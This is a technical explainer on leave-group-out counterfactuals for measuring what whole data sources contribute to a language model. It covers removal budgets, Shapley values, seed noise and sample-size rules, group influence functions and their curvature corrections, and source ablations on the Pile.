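# Leave-group-out counterfactuals: measuring what whole data sources contribute to an AI model

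## What it means to remove a source from training

A leave-group-out counterfactual compares a machine-learning model trained on all of its data with a version trained without a whole part of that data, such as a dataset, a website, a language, a topic, or everything that one contributor supplied. A developer wants to know which data are worth paying for, a publisher may want to know what its articles contributed to a commercial model, and a safety researcher may want to know whether a model would still be hazardous if it had never seen certain texts. Training blends the effects of all the text into one set of numbers, so inspecting the finished model can't answer these questions. Someone has to train the second model or estimate what it would have been like.

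Most of this work concerns language models. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which start out random and number in the hundreds of millions even for a small model. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the software repeatedly draws a batch of text, computes how badly the model predicts it, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would improve the prediction. This continues for thousands of steps or many more. The error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fall of 0.01 nats means the model gives the right token about 1% more probability on (geometric) average.

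A source is a part of the training data with a common origin, such as a dataset, a website or a publisher. A domain is a part with common content or form, such as medicine or computer code. Groups of either kind form a partition if they do not overlap and together cover all the data. Developers choose how often to sample from each group, which sets the share $p_j$ of training tokens that comes from group $j$. These shares add up to 1 and make up the data mixture. An ablation is an experiment that compares models trained with and without some ingredient.

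Now let $f$ be some quantity measured on a finished model, such as its loss on a test text or its score in an exam. The leave-group-out effect of a group $G$ is

$$\Delta_G = f(\text{model trained without } G) - f(\text{model trained on everything}).$$

A positive effect means that the group helped if $f$ is a loss, but that it hurt if $f$ is an exam score. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, subtract in this order, using loss as $f$. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, subtract in the opposite order, so anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check the sign convention first. The effect depends on $f$ as well as $G$. Removing all computer code from training could ruin a model's programming score without changing its loss on nineteenth-century novels.

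### What fills the gap

The definition doesn't specify what happens to the training time that $G$ used to occupy. Suppose a developer trains on 100 billion tokens, of which 8 billion come from medical journals. In smaller-budget removal, the developer drops the journals and trains on the remaining 92 billion tokens. In same-budget removal, the developer still trains on 100 billion tokens, but samples all the other sources more heavily. In replacement, the developer replaces the journals with 8 billion tokens of some specified text, such as medical pages from the open web.

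Same-budget removal has a simple arithmetic. When group $k$ goes, every other share $p_j$ becomes $p_j/(1-p_k)$. A news source that supplied 20 billion tokens now supplies 0.20/0.92 of the total, or about 21.7 billion, and every other source grows by the same 8.7%. So a sample of everything else takes over the journals' 8 billion tokens. To see what the comparison then measures, pretend for a moment that a token from source $j$ is always worth the same amount $v_j$, so that $f=\sum_j p_j v_j$. The effect works out as

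$$\Delta_k = p_k\,(\bar v_{-k} - v_k),$$

where $\bar v_{-k}$ is the average worth of a token from the other sources, weighted by their shares. If the journals are exactly as useful as the average of the rest, their effect is zero, however useful that is. Improve the other sources and the journals' effect shrinks or changes sign, although nobody has touched the journals. (Real tokens have diminishing returns, so the formula is only a guide, and a better one for small shares than for large ones.)

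Isonuma and Titov mainly study a way to estimate such effects with less computation, by making a trained model unlearn a dataset. In an appendix, they also test how much the choice of budget matters. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on eight datasets totaling 320,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. The datasets ranged from 16,000 sequences (Wikipedia, for example) to 96,000 (Pile-CC, a collection of web pages). They measured the loss on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated toxic statements about minority groups. When they dropped a dataset and trained on whatever was left, the large datasets appeared more influential, because removing them also meant training the model less. Without Pile-CC, for example, it had only 224,000 sequences to learn from. When Isonuma and Titov held the number of training steps fixed, the large datasets' influence was no longer overstated.

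They prefer the same-budget version because a developer with a fixed amount of computing power wants to know which datasets to use it on. That seems right for that developer. But a developer who loses the right to use a source, and has no other text to train on, ends up with fewer tokens, so the figure for that case should include the effect of training on fewer tokens, as the smaller-budget version does. Same-budget removal also increases repetition when the removed dataset is large. To fill 320,000 places from 224,000 sequences, the model must see each sequence about 1.4 times on average.

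Many experimenters fix the number of passes over the data rather than the number of steps, so deleting data also reduces the training budget. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attributing a model's behaviour to its training examples, deletes up to a quarter of a training set while keeping the number of passes at three, and cautions that the changes it measures partly reflect the shorter training.

### Sources that teach the same things

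A second difficulty would remain even with an unlimited budget. For example, a model might score 50 on an exam, plus 10 if its training data includes source A, source B or both, and another 10 if it includes source C. A and B could be two news agencies that report the same events. With all three sources included, the score is 70.

| Sources removed | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70 | – |
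| A | 70 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 0 |
| C | 60 | −10 |
| A and B | 60 | −10 |
| A, B and C | 50 | −20 |

A and B are substitutes. The model can learn the same things from either, so removing one alone changes nothing. A developer who looked only at the single removals could conclude that both sources are worthless, drop both, and lose 10 points. The effects of removing each of the three sources alone add up to a loss of 10 points, but removing all three together loses 20. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), describes the same pattern among individual training examples, in which the total effect of a group of related examples is much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

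The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, divides the credit differently. Put the sources in some order, add them to the training data one at a time, and credit each with the rise in the score when it arrives. Then average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[f(\text{sources before } i, \text{ and } i) - f(\text{sources before } i)\big].$$

Three sources can be added in six orders. A comes before B in three of them and adds 10 points each time. In the other three, B has already added those points and A adds nothing, so A averages 5 points, as does B. C adds 10 in every order. The values 5, 5 and 10 sum to 20, the full gain from 50 to 70, which makes them attractive for dividing a payment among contributors. But they predict the effect of a withdrawal poorly, since no removal in the table lowers the score by 5. Removing A has no effect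 on the score if B is still in the training data, and lowers it by 10 if B has already been removed.

The Shapley value also takes a lot of compute. In principle, it needs a trained model for every subset of the sources, which is 8 models for three sources and over a million for twenty. A leave-group-out effect would need only two models if training were perfectly repeatable.

### Seed noise and the number of runs

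Two training runs on identical data produce different models unless the experimenter fixes every random choice, including the initial parameters and the order of the data. A number called the seed controls these choices, and seed noise is the variation between runs that differ only in them. *Signal and Noise* (2025) splits seed noise into noise from initialisation and noise from data order. To measure the first, it proposes training several models from different seeds, averaging each model's scores over its last few saved copies, and taking the standard deviation of those averages across models. It estimates the second in the same way.

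*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) estimates that the loss of small language models has a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats between repeated runs, pooled over 16 training configurations. Benchmark scores are often noisier. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three runs of a model with 1.6 billion parameters that shared the first 90% of training and differed only in the data for the last 10%. The average score over ten tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but scores on single tasks differed by more than a point, such as 63.1 against 64.8 on one test of common sense. Runs with different seeds from the start could well differ more.

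Noise of this size can flip the sign of a result. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies models trained on artificial data before ordinary text. At 3 billion parameters, the effect on a grammar test called BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, and the ordinary model's scores varied by 1.6 points. A single run of each kind could therefore have shown either help or harm.

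The remedy is to train several models per condition and compare averages, and a standard formula gives the number. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the true effect. With $n$ runs in each condition, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that bar 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, so $\delta = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, and solving for $n$ gives

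$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, recommended memorizing this rule for pharmaceutical research, and Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives the derivation. The rule is crude. It treats $\sigma$ as known, and when it gives an $n$ of two or three, the real requirement is somewhat higher.

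With the 0.0036 nats from above, the rule gives about two runs per condition for an effect of 0.01 nats, which in practice means a few. An effect of 0.001 nats needs about 207 runs per condition, because an effect ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many runs.

The main reason to work with groups is that a single document's effect is too small to detect. Suppose a source contains a million documents, and removing it raises the loss by 0.02 nats, which a handful of runs could detect. If the documents contribute equally and their contributions add up, each accounts for 0.00000002 nats, and detecting that would take roughly 500 billion runs per condition. In general, under these assumptions, a group of $m$ documents needs $m^2$ times fewer runs than one of its members. The figures are invented and the assumptions are generous (documents that substitute for one another violate the second),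 but no plausible correction would make a single document's effect measurable.

Even when many training examples change at once, the random seed can affect a model's output more than the change in data does. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained models on many random subsets of their training data. For a given test item, they compared the variance in output due to the seed with the variance due to the choice of subset. The seed variance was 0.19 and 0.39 times the subset variance for two language tasks, and 3.43 times the subset variance for an image classifier.

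### Measuring a single example anyway

Researchers who study single examples usually try to estimate the expected leave-one-out effect, which is the effect of deleting one example, averaged over the randomness of training. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that the noise from retraining often obscures this effect, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that a stable estimate may require an extremely large number of training runs.

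Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy." They treat training as a draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how that distribution changes when an example is removed. They tested this on a tiny network that predicts measurements from a dataset on concrete. In individual runs, the predicted effects of deleting single examples had about zero correlation with the results of retraining. As they averaged over more seeds, into the hundreds, the correlation approached 90%. The effect of one example was therefore real and predictable, but detecting it required training a small network hundreds of times for each deletion.

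Their distributional view also captures effects that a comparison of averages can miss. In a toy regression problem, deleting one point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. On the concrete data, they ranked random subsets twice, by the shift in the average and by the change in variance, and the top tenths of the two rankings had only 8% in common. A leave-group-out effect defined as a difference of averages misses such changes in variance, for groups as well as single examples.

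Measuring the effect of removing data by retraining takes considerable compute even for a small language model. *LoRIF* trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on only 1,024 sequences and measured the effect of deleting each of 50 sequences in turn. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on the full dataset and 50 models with one sequence left out, for a total of 2,550 runs. Two methods based on influence functions (estimates computed from a trained model's gradients, without retraining) then ranked the deletions, and their rankings had average correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the measured effects. These correlations are modest, even though the dataset was so small that each sequence made up about a thousandth of it.

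*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, August 2026) comes closest to a real single-example counterfactual in pretraining. Speck and Shepard trained 32 models of the GPT-2 small size from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, in four conditions with eight seeds each. The four runs for each seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when three of them received a substitute for one of the 256 rows in the batch. The substitute row contained a 194-token passage, which was either a true story about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964, an invented one about a session pianist named Gizmo Harrington, or random characters. The fourth run kept its original row. In the terms used above, this is a replacement of a single row.

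Fifty steps later, in all eight seeds, the models that had seen a story predicted it better than the models that had seen the other story, by 0.039 nats for Harrington and 0.044 for Nicol. By the end of training the differences were +0.0095 and −0.0093 nats, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Speck and Shepard calculated the smallest effect that their eight pairs of runs would detect 80% of the time. For Harrington it was 0.025 nats, so an effect of the early size would probably have shown up, and its absence is decent evidence of forgetting. For Nicol it was 0.079 nats, almost twice the early effect, so the final measurement could easily have missed an effect as large as the early one. Speck and Shepard also chose this measurement after their planned comparison had found nothing, which is a reason to repeat the experiment.

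Sharing a seed between runs should help, because whatever two runs have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If their results have correlation $\rho$, the required number of runs is multiplied by $1-\rho$. In this experiment $\rho$ was close to zero for the planned measure, which indicates how far apart two finished models are, so pairing saved almost nothing. On general text that no model had trained on, the Harrington and Nicol models differed by 0.00044 nats, below the detectable minimum of 0.0013. If the true difference were as large as the observed one, establishing it would take around 50 pairs of runs, or about a thousand hours of computing at 9.8 hours per run. That estimate is for one passage, at one point in training, in a model that is very small by 2026 standards.

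Single documents can still matter. The argument from noise assumes that $f$ is something broad, to which a great many documents each contribute a little. That assumption fails for a rare fact or a passage that the model has memorised. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the classic extreme case from statistics, in which one outlying point can tilt a fitted straight line by any amount. The second experiment in *LoRIF* offers suggestive evidence that small amounts of data can matter for language models too. For each of ten test passages, the experimenters used attribution scores to pick the 128 training blocks, out of 232,585, that seemed to matter most to that passage, and retrained without them. Those blocks were 0.055% of the data, too little to shorten training noticeably, but removing them raised perplexity on the passage (the exponential of the loss) by about 0.9 on average.

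A model can learn a fact from even less text. In the 2.5 billion tokens that Speck and Shepard used for training, Jimmie Nicol's full name occurs four times, three of them in a single document. If a model trained on that text can name the drummer who replaced Ringo Starr in 1964, it probably learned the answer from a couple of documents. If $f$ is the probability of that answer, deleting those documents could change $f$ enough to measure in a few runs, while the loss on general text would hardly change.

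## Adding up single-example scores to predict a group's removal

Retraining can rarely detect what one ordinary document contributed, but a formula can still give that document a score. A developer who scored every training example could add up the scores by website, publisher or contributor to estimate the effect of removing each one, without training a second model. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared such totals with the effects of real removals. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The model is small enough to retrain thousands of times. Because they penalized large weights, it also has only one best set of parameters, so there is no seed noise and a single retraining gives a group's actual effect.

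### From gradients to a group's score

Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty (regularisation). Now lower the weight of every example in a group $W$ from 1 to $1-t$. At $t=0$ nothing has changed, and at $t=1$ the group has gone. Let $\theta(t)$ be the best parameters at each stage. At a minimum all the slopes cancel, so

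$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla\ell_i(\theta(t)) - t\sum_{i\in W}\nabla\ell_i(\theta(t)) + \lambda\,\theta(t) = 0.$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ lists the slopes of example $i$'s loss, one for each parameter. Differentiating the equation with respect to $t$ at $t=0$ gives

$$H\,\theta'(0) = g_W, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta'(0) = H^{-1}g_W, \qquad g_W=\sum_{i\in W}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training objective, which describes how sharply the objective curves in each direction. Multiplying a slope by the inverse of $H$ gives the distance the parameters move, which is large in directions where the objective is flat and small where it curves sharply.

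The last step is an extrapolation. $\theta'(0)$ is the speed at which the parameters start to move as the group's weight begins to fall, and the estimate assumes that they keep that speed until the weight reaches zero. It also assumes that the measured quantity $f$ changes in a straight line along the way. The result is

$$\hat\Delta_W = \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g_W = \sum_{i\in W}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

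Each term on the right is the influence-function estimate for one example, and their sum is the group influence. The estimate is additive because the same $H^{-1}$ multiplies every gradient, whatever else is in the group. Sharing $H^{-1}$ also saves computation, because the product $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}$ needs computing only once for each measured quantity. After that, each example takes one dot product and each new grouping takes only additions. However, additivity means that the estimate for two sources together always equals the sum of their separate estimates, which is wrong for substitutes.

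### Seventeen hundred groups per dataset

Koh and colleagues used five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 examples, covering hospital readmissions, spam, two image tasks and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups (slightly fewer for one of the image tasks), each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained the model without each group in turn. They wanted to make the estimate fail, so they built most of the groups from examples that had something in common. Some groups shared a feature value or a class, and others came from clusters of similar examples. In another 1,200, the examples all had strongly positive, or all strongly negative, estimated influence on some test example.

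The estimates still ranked the groups well. Spearman rank correlations between estimated and actual effects, where 1 means the same order, ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the datasets and the three quantities measured (the prediction on a test example, the loss on it, and the loss on the removed examples themselves). The estimated sizes were often badly wrong and usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. The test loss curves upward as the parameters change, which adds a positive amount to every actual effect. This makes increases larger and decreases smaller than the linear estimates.

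The design probably inflates the correlations somewhat. The groups vary a hundredfold in size, and many consist of examples picked for their extreme scores, so the actual effects vary widely and are easier to rank. A developer comparing a dozen sources of similar size would find them harder to rank.

Two further tests used groups that already existed in the data. In the chemical-disease task, a model has to decide whether a sentence states that a chemical causes a disease. The training labels came from 28 labelling functions, small programs that each label a sentence or abstain. When several functions labelled the same sentence, Koh and colleagues gave each its own copy with a fraction of the weight, so that the groups didn't overlap. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects on test loss was 1. A function's influence increased with the number of sentences it labelled, but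 not with its accuracy. Class balance explains at least part of this pattern. Each function gives only positive or only negative labels, so removing one that labelled many sentences shifts the balance between the classes, which improves the model on one class and harms it on the other.

The other test used MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether the second sentence agrees with the first, contradicts it or does neither. The groups were the 380 crowdworkers who wrote the second sentences. Estimated and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text, but the number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence. One person wrote 35,000 examples, about 9% of the data, and had negative influence. The paper gives conflicting accounts of what that meant. The main text reports that test performance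 got worse when Koh and colleagues retrained without those examples, while an appendix says the worker had lowered performance on many genres. The model was only 50.4% accurate on the three-way choice, so these results may not carry over to a better one. Still, paying contributors by volume would have tracked influence reasonably well for the labelling functions but poorly for the crowdworkers.

### Why the estimate falls short

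A model with one parameter and a quadratic loss shows where the missing effect goes. Let $H$ be the curvature of the total loss, and let the group's share of the loss have slope $g$ and curvature $H_W$ at the trained parameter. The total slope there is zero, so the remaining data have slope $-g$ and curvature $H-H_W$, and their minimum lies at a distance

$$\frac{g}{H-H_W} \qquad\text{where group influence predicts}\qquad \frac{g}{H}.$$

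Removing the group also removes its share of the curvature, which limits how far the parameter moves. The estimate ignores this, so the actual change is larger than the estimate by a factor of $1/(1-H_W/H)$, where $H$ is the total curvature and $H_W$ is the group's share. The factor is 1.33 for a group with a quarter of the curvature and 2 for a group with half.

As a simple example, suppose a model's only parameter is the mean of 100 numbers, which minimises the sum of squared distances to them. The mean is 50, and 25 of the numbers have a mean of 80. Removing those 25 lowers the overall mean to 40, a change of −10. The estimated influence of removing a single number $x$ is $(50-x)/100$, and the estimates for the 25 numbers add up to −7.5.

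If every group held the same share of the curvature, all the estimates would be too small by the same factor and the ranking would be perfect. With many parameters, the corresponding calculation replaces $H^{-1}$ with $(H-H_W)^{-1}$. This is a Newton step, one step of a standard optimisation method, taken from the trained parameters on the remaining data. Koh and colleagues found that it closely matched the actual effects on most of the datasets they tried, so the lost curvature accounts for most of the error. They also found that stronger regularisation raised the correlations, which fits this explanation because the penalty adds curvature that removing examples doesn't reduce.

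But the share of curvature can differ between groups, and between directions within a group. Suppose a model has two parameters, each with a total curvature of 10, and a group has a slope of 1 in both. The estimated change in each parameter is 0.1. If the group contributes 8 units of the curvature in the first parameter and 1 in the second, retraining without the group changes them by 1/2 and 1/9. For a prediction equal to the first parameter minus twice the second, the estimated change is −0.1 and the actual change is +0.28.

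Koh and colleagues built a counterexample of this kind from 120 points in 60 dimensions. For every pair of points, they measured the angle between the parameter change given by group influence and the Newton step. They kept the 120 pairs with the largest angles, then solved for a test point that would eliminate the correlation. For some pairs, the influence and Newton predictions had opposite signs. In another counterexample, they removed only repeated copies of a single point. The influence estimate then always has the right sign but is too small, by a factor that grows as fewer points remain in the same direction. With four distinct points on two axes, they could set that factor separately for each axis, so a group with a low estimate could have a larger effect than one with a high estimate.

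Koh and colleagues chose the data and the groups to produce these failures, and compared group influence with the Newton step rather than with retraining. The counterexamples therefore show that the correlation is not guaranteed, but not how often it fails in practice. With regularisation as weak as in the experiments, the paper's theory allows very different errors for different groups, yet the measured points lay close to a single curve. The paper leaves open why the errors are so consistent on real data.

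Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, settled part of the theory for logistic regression on random Gaussian data. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $d$ the number of parameters and $k$ the number of examples removed. For randomly chosen groups, they proved that the Newton step's typical error grows as $kd/n^2$, while its distance from the influence estimate grows as $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$. Dividing the distance by the error gives $\sqrt{k/d}+\sqrt{d/k}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the Newton step is clearly more accurate when $k$ and $d$ are very different. For the least favourable groups, the proof establishes a clear advantage only when $d$ is much larger than $k$. The proof also requires $k$ to be much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. In a dataset of a million examples, this limits it to groups of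 well under a thousand, which excludes most data sources.

### Corrections for lost curvature

A Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every group, which is the computation influence functions were meant to avoid. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a correction that needs less computation: take a Newton step for each example separately and add the results. This helps when a model has about as many parameters as examples or more, since a single example can then account for much of the curvature in some direction. It helps little when a large group is removed from a small model's training data. In the averaging example, correcting each of the 25 numbers separately changes the total from −7.5 to about −7.6, still well short of the actual change of −10.

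Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct the usual estimate for the group as a whole. When they lower the weight of a group that makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, they raise the weight of everything else to keep the total constant, as in same-budget removal. This multiplies the usual estimate by $1/(1-p)$, which is exact for a quadratic loss if the group's examples have average curvature. A further term adjusts for any difference between the group's curvature and the average. Suppose a quarter of the examples hold 40% of the curvature in a one-parameter model. The actual change is 1.67 times the usual estimate. Applying the factor $1/(1-p)$ gives 1.33 times the usual estimate, and adding the further term brings this to 1.6.

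Basu and colleagues tested the correction mainly on logistic regression, removing groups of up to 60% of the data. On handwritten digits, when they removed more than 36% of the examples at random, the correction almost always improved the correlation with retraining by over 40%. For groups from a single class, it improved the correlation by at least 15%, even when the groups were small. On a neural network with two hidden layers, both the plain and the corrected estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the actual effects.

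Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, returned to this problem with groups of deliberately similar examples. They retrained from scratch without each group, on six pairings of a dataset and a model that ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. The plain sum had a strong rank correlation with the actual effects on handwritten digits, but almost none on the harder pairings. The correction of Basu and colleagues gave unstable results. Heo and colleagues keep the plain estimate $\delta$ of the parameter change and add the curvature of the measured quantity, using

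$$f(\hat\theta+\delta)-f(\hat\theta)\approx \nabla f^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_f\,\delta,$$

where $H_f$ is the Hessian of $f$. Since $\delta$ is a sum over examples, the second term is a sum over pairs of examples, and it is positive for pairs that change $f$ in similar ways. It raised the correlation in all six settings, by as much as 0.67.

These experiments are closer than those of Koh and colleagues to the removal of a real source from a neural network, and they are discouraging for the plain sum. The high correlations of 2019 came from logistic regression, and it would be rash to assume them for a language model. (Unlearning, which changes the trained model itself, offers an alternative that doesn't require inverting a Hessian.)

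### Members that pull in opposite directions

A group influence near zero can mean that no member matters much, or that some members push $f$ up strongly while others push it down. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish these cases. It shows that the usual group estimate corresponds to the centre of the members' estimated parameter changes. Adding up the scores discards the spread around that centre, which the paper calls Bregman information. For a single measured quantity, Bregman information is half the variance of the members' influence scores. For each of three models, random groups containing 1% of the data tended to have larger errors in the group estimate when their spread was greater.

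Opposing effects may also cancel after retraining, so cancellation isn't itself a mistake. It causes errors when the opposing parts need different corrections, as in the two-parameter example, where contributions of 0.1 and −0.2 should have been 0.5 and −0.22. Choi and colleagues therefore split each group into two clusters and recalculate how far the parameters should move in each cluster's direction, using the group's curvature. Compared with rescaling the whole group's estimate by one factor, this raised the median $R^2$ (which, unlike a rank correlation, penalises predictions of the wrong size) from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression and from 0.965 to 0.975 for ResNet-9. For a smaller network on handwritten digits, the median was already 0.993 with the single factor.

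Those figures measure agreement with the proximal Bregman response function, not with retraining. This function starts from the trained model, removes the group's loss, and finds new parameters while penalising changes in both the parameters and the model's outputs on the training data. It therefore describes a local shift in an existing model, whereas a network trained from scratch without the group could end up with different parameters. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work showing large gaps between influence estimates and retraining for neural networks. They use the local reference because influence functions approximate it in such networks, which is reasonable for studying the approximation. But the groups were also random, which makes prediction easier because the remaining data resemble the data removed. Whether the correction would help predict the effect of removing a whole website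 is an open question. Their logistic regression used the Dogfish image dataset, on which Koh and colleagues had already retrained without 1,700 groups, so testing the correction against retraining there would have taken little compute.

### Adding data instead of removing it

Most recent work on groups is about choosing training data, so it has to predict the effect of adding examples. In the one-parameter model, adding a group changes the parameter by $g/(H+H_W)$, which is less than $g/H$. Group influence therefore overestimates the change, whereas for removal it underestimates it. The overestimate is worst for groups of similar examples, which are what a developer gets by taking the examples with the highest scores.

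Heo and colleagues measured the damage on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. From about 270,000 instruction-response examples, they selected 5% separately for each of seven tasks, fine-tuned the model on the selected examples, and averaged the results over five seeds. Random selection gave a mean score of 63.0. Selecting the examples with the highest plain influence scores gave a mean of 57.3, and on a school mathematics test it gave 19.4, compared with 46.8 for random selection. Adding the pairwise term, which penalises examples that resemble those already chosen, raised the mean to 66.9.

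Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, bring interactions between examples into pretraining with a method called Group-MATES. An earlier version of the paper, *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* (2025), describes how it learns them. Yu and colleagues took a partly trained language model, trained it briefly on two documents in succession, and recorded how much its loss on a set of reference tasks fell. They did this for 80,000 pairs. A smaller model then learned to predict the joint influence of documents $a$ and $b$ as

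$$I(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{s(a,b)}{\beta}-1\right)I(b),$$

where $I$ is a document's individual influence, $s$ is a similarity between −1 and 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers that start at 1 and change in training. At the starting values, a second document with similarity 1 adds nothing, one with similarity 0 adds its full influence, and one with similarity −1 counts double. In one pair that strengthened each other, one text solved an equation using the greatest common divisor and the other defined the term.

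In the earlier version, a model with 412 million parameters averaged 0.235 over 22 tasks with the full method, 0.227 without the similarity term and 0.214 with random selection. The interactions captured by the similarity term therefore accounted for about a third of the gain over random selection. The final version reports relative gains of 3.5% to 9.4% over random selection at three scales, almost twice those of the best methods that score documents individually.

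This is good evidence that interactions matter in language-model pretraining, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing a source. The smaller model is trained on the immediate effect of two documents on one checkpoint, whereas a publisher's archive may hold millions of documents spread throughout the language model's training. The predictor also often missed the strongest cases of documents reinforcing each other, though it matched the measured pairs when documents weakened each other's effect.

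## Retraining without one source at a time: experiments on the Pile

The most direct way to measure what a source contributes is to pretrain the model again without it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) did this for nine domains of a dataset called the Pile. The full study included 28 pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters each and was, to their knowledge, the largest publicly documented study of how to choose pretraining data. Models of that size are tiny by 2026 standards and some of the study's advice is outdated, but the experiment is still a clear example of the method.

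### Nine domains, ten models

The Pile is a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. Longpre and colleagues grouped these into nine domains that a developer might license or collect separately. The largest was Common Crawl, a filtered set of pages from a public archive of the web. OpenWeb contained pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts. The others were books, English Wikipedia, biomedical articles from PubMed, academic papers, computer code with some mathematics, legal documents and patents, and Social, a mix of subtitles, chat logs and emails.

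They trained one model on all the domains and nine more, each with a different domain left out. The paper lists a single training length for models of this size, 88,064 steps or about 185 billion tokens, so these were very probably same-budget removals, in which more data from the remaining domains replaces what was removed. Without Common Crawl, for instance, the share of code rises from 19% to 26%, so the measured effect comes partly from training on more code.

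Longpre and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) each model on one question-answering dataset and tested it on 27 such datasets, grouped into seven overlapping families. The table shows how removing each domain changed the results compared with the full-data model. The numbers are probably percentages, since the paper calculates its toxicity scores that way. A negative number means the domain had helped.

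| Domain removed | Share of data | Average | Web tests | Common sense | Wikipedia tests | Contrast sets | Academic tests | Biomedical tests | Book test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 | −3.7 | −3.5 | −0.8 | +3.5 | +3.5 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | −5.3 | −4.4 | −1.3 | +7.2 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −6.3 | −6.5 | −3.5 | −4.4 | −1.6 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
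| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −1.4 | −4.1 | −5.8 | −2.0 | −2.9 | +0.6 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Legal | 9.0% | −0.6 | −2.9 | −2.6 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +3.8 |
| Academic | 12.9% | +0.2 | −2.5 | −1.1 | −0.3 | +4.3 | +2.2 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| PubMed | 14.9% | −1.2 | −3.0 | −5.9 | −0.3 | +3.9 | −1.5 | −5.8 | +3.9 |
| Code | 19.1% | −0.1 | −3.1 | −5.8 | −0.5 | +4.4 | +1.2 | −1.2 | +2.9 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | −6.2 | −8.0 | −3.2 | −5.2 | −5.9 | −4.6 | −2.9 |

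Removing Common Crawl lowered results the most on average, and lowered them in every family. Removing Books had the second-largest effect, with an average loss of 2.7. How the two compare per unit of data depends on which of the paper's figures for the size of Books is used. By the paper's percentages of data removed, losing Books lowered results about twice as much per percentage point as losing Common Crawl. The paper also lists Books at 118 of the Pile's 825 gigabytes, or 14%, and at that share the two effects would be about equal per unit of data. Removing code, nearly a fifth of the data, made almost no difference to the average, as one might expect, since the tests involve no programming.

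Removing the domain that matched a set of tests did not always lower the results most. Removing PubMed lowered the biomedical results by 5.8, and removing Common Crawl lowered them by 4.6. The academic results, however, fell by 5.9 without Common Crawl and rose by 2.2 without the academic papers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so many topics that they contain most of the academic information, which would make them partial substitutes for the papers. Another probable reason is that many of the academic tests are school-level science questions, for which research preprints are not an obvious source.

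Common Crawl, OpenWeb and Books also contributed most to the models' handling of toxic language. Removing any one of them made the model 1.3% to 1.9% worse at recognising toxic statements and 2.1% to 6.2% less prone to produce them.
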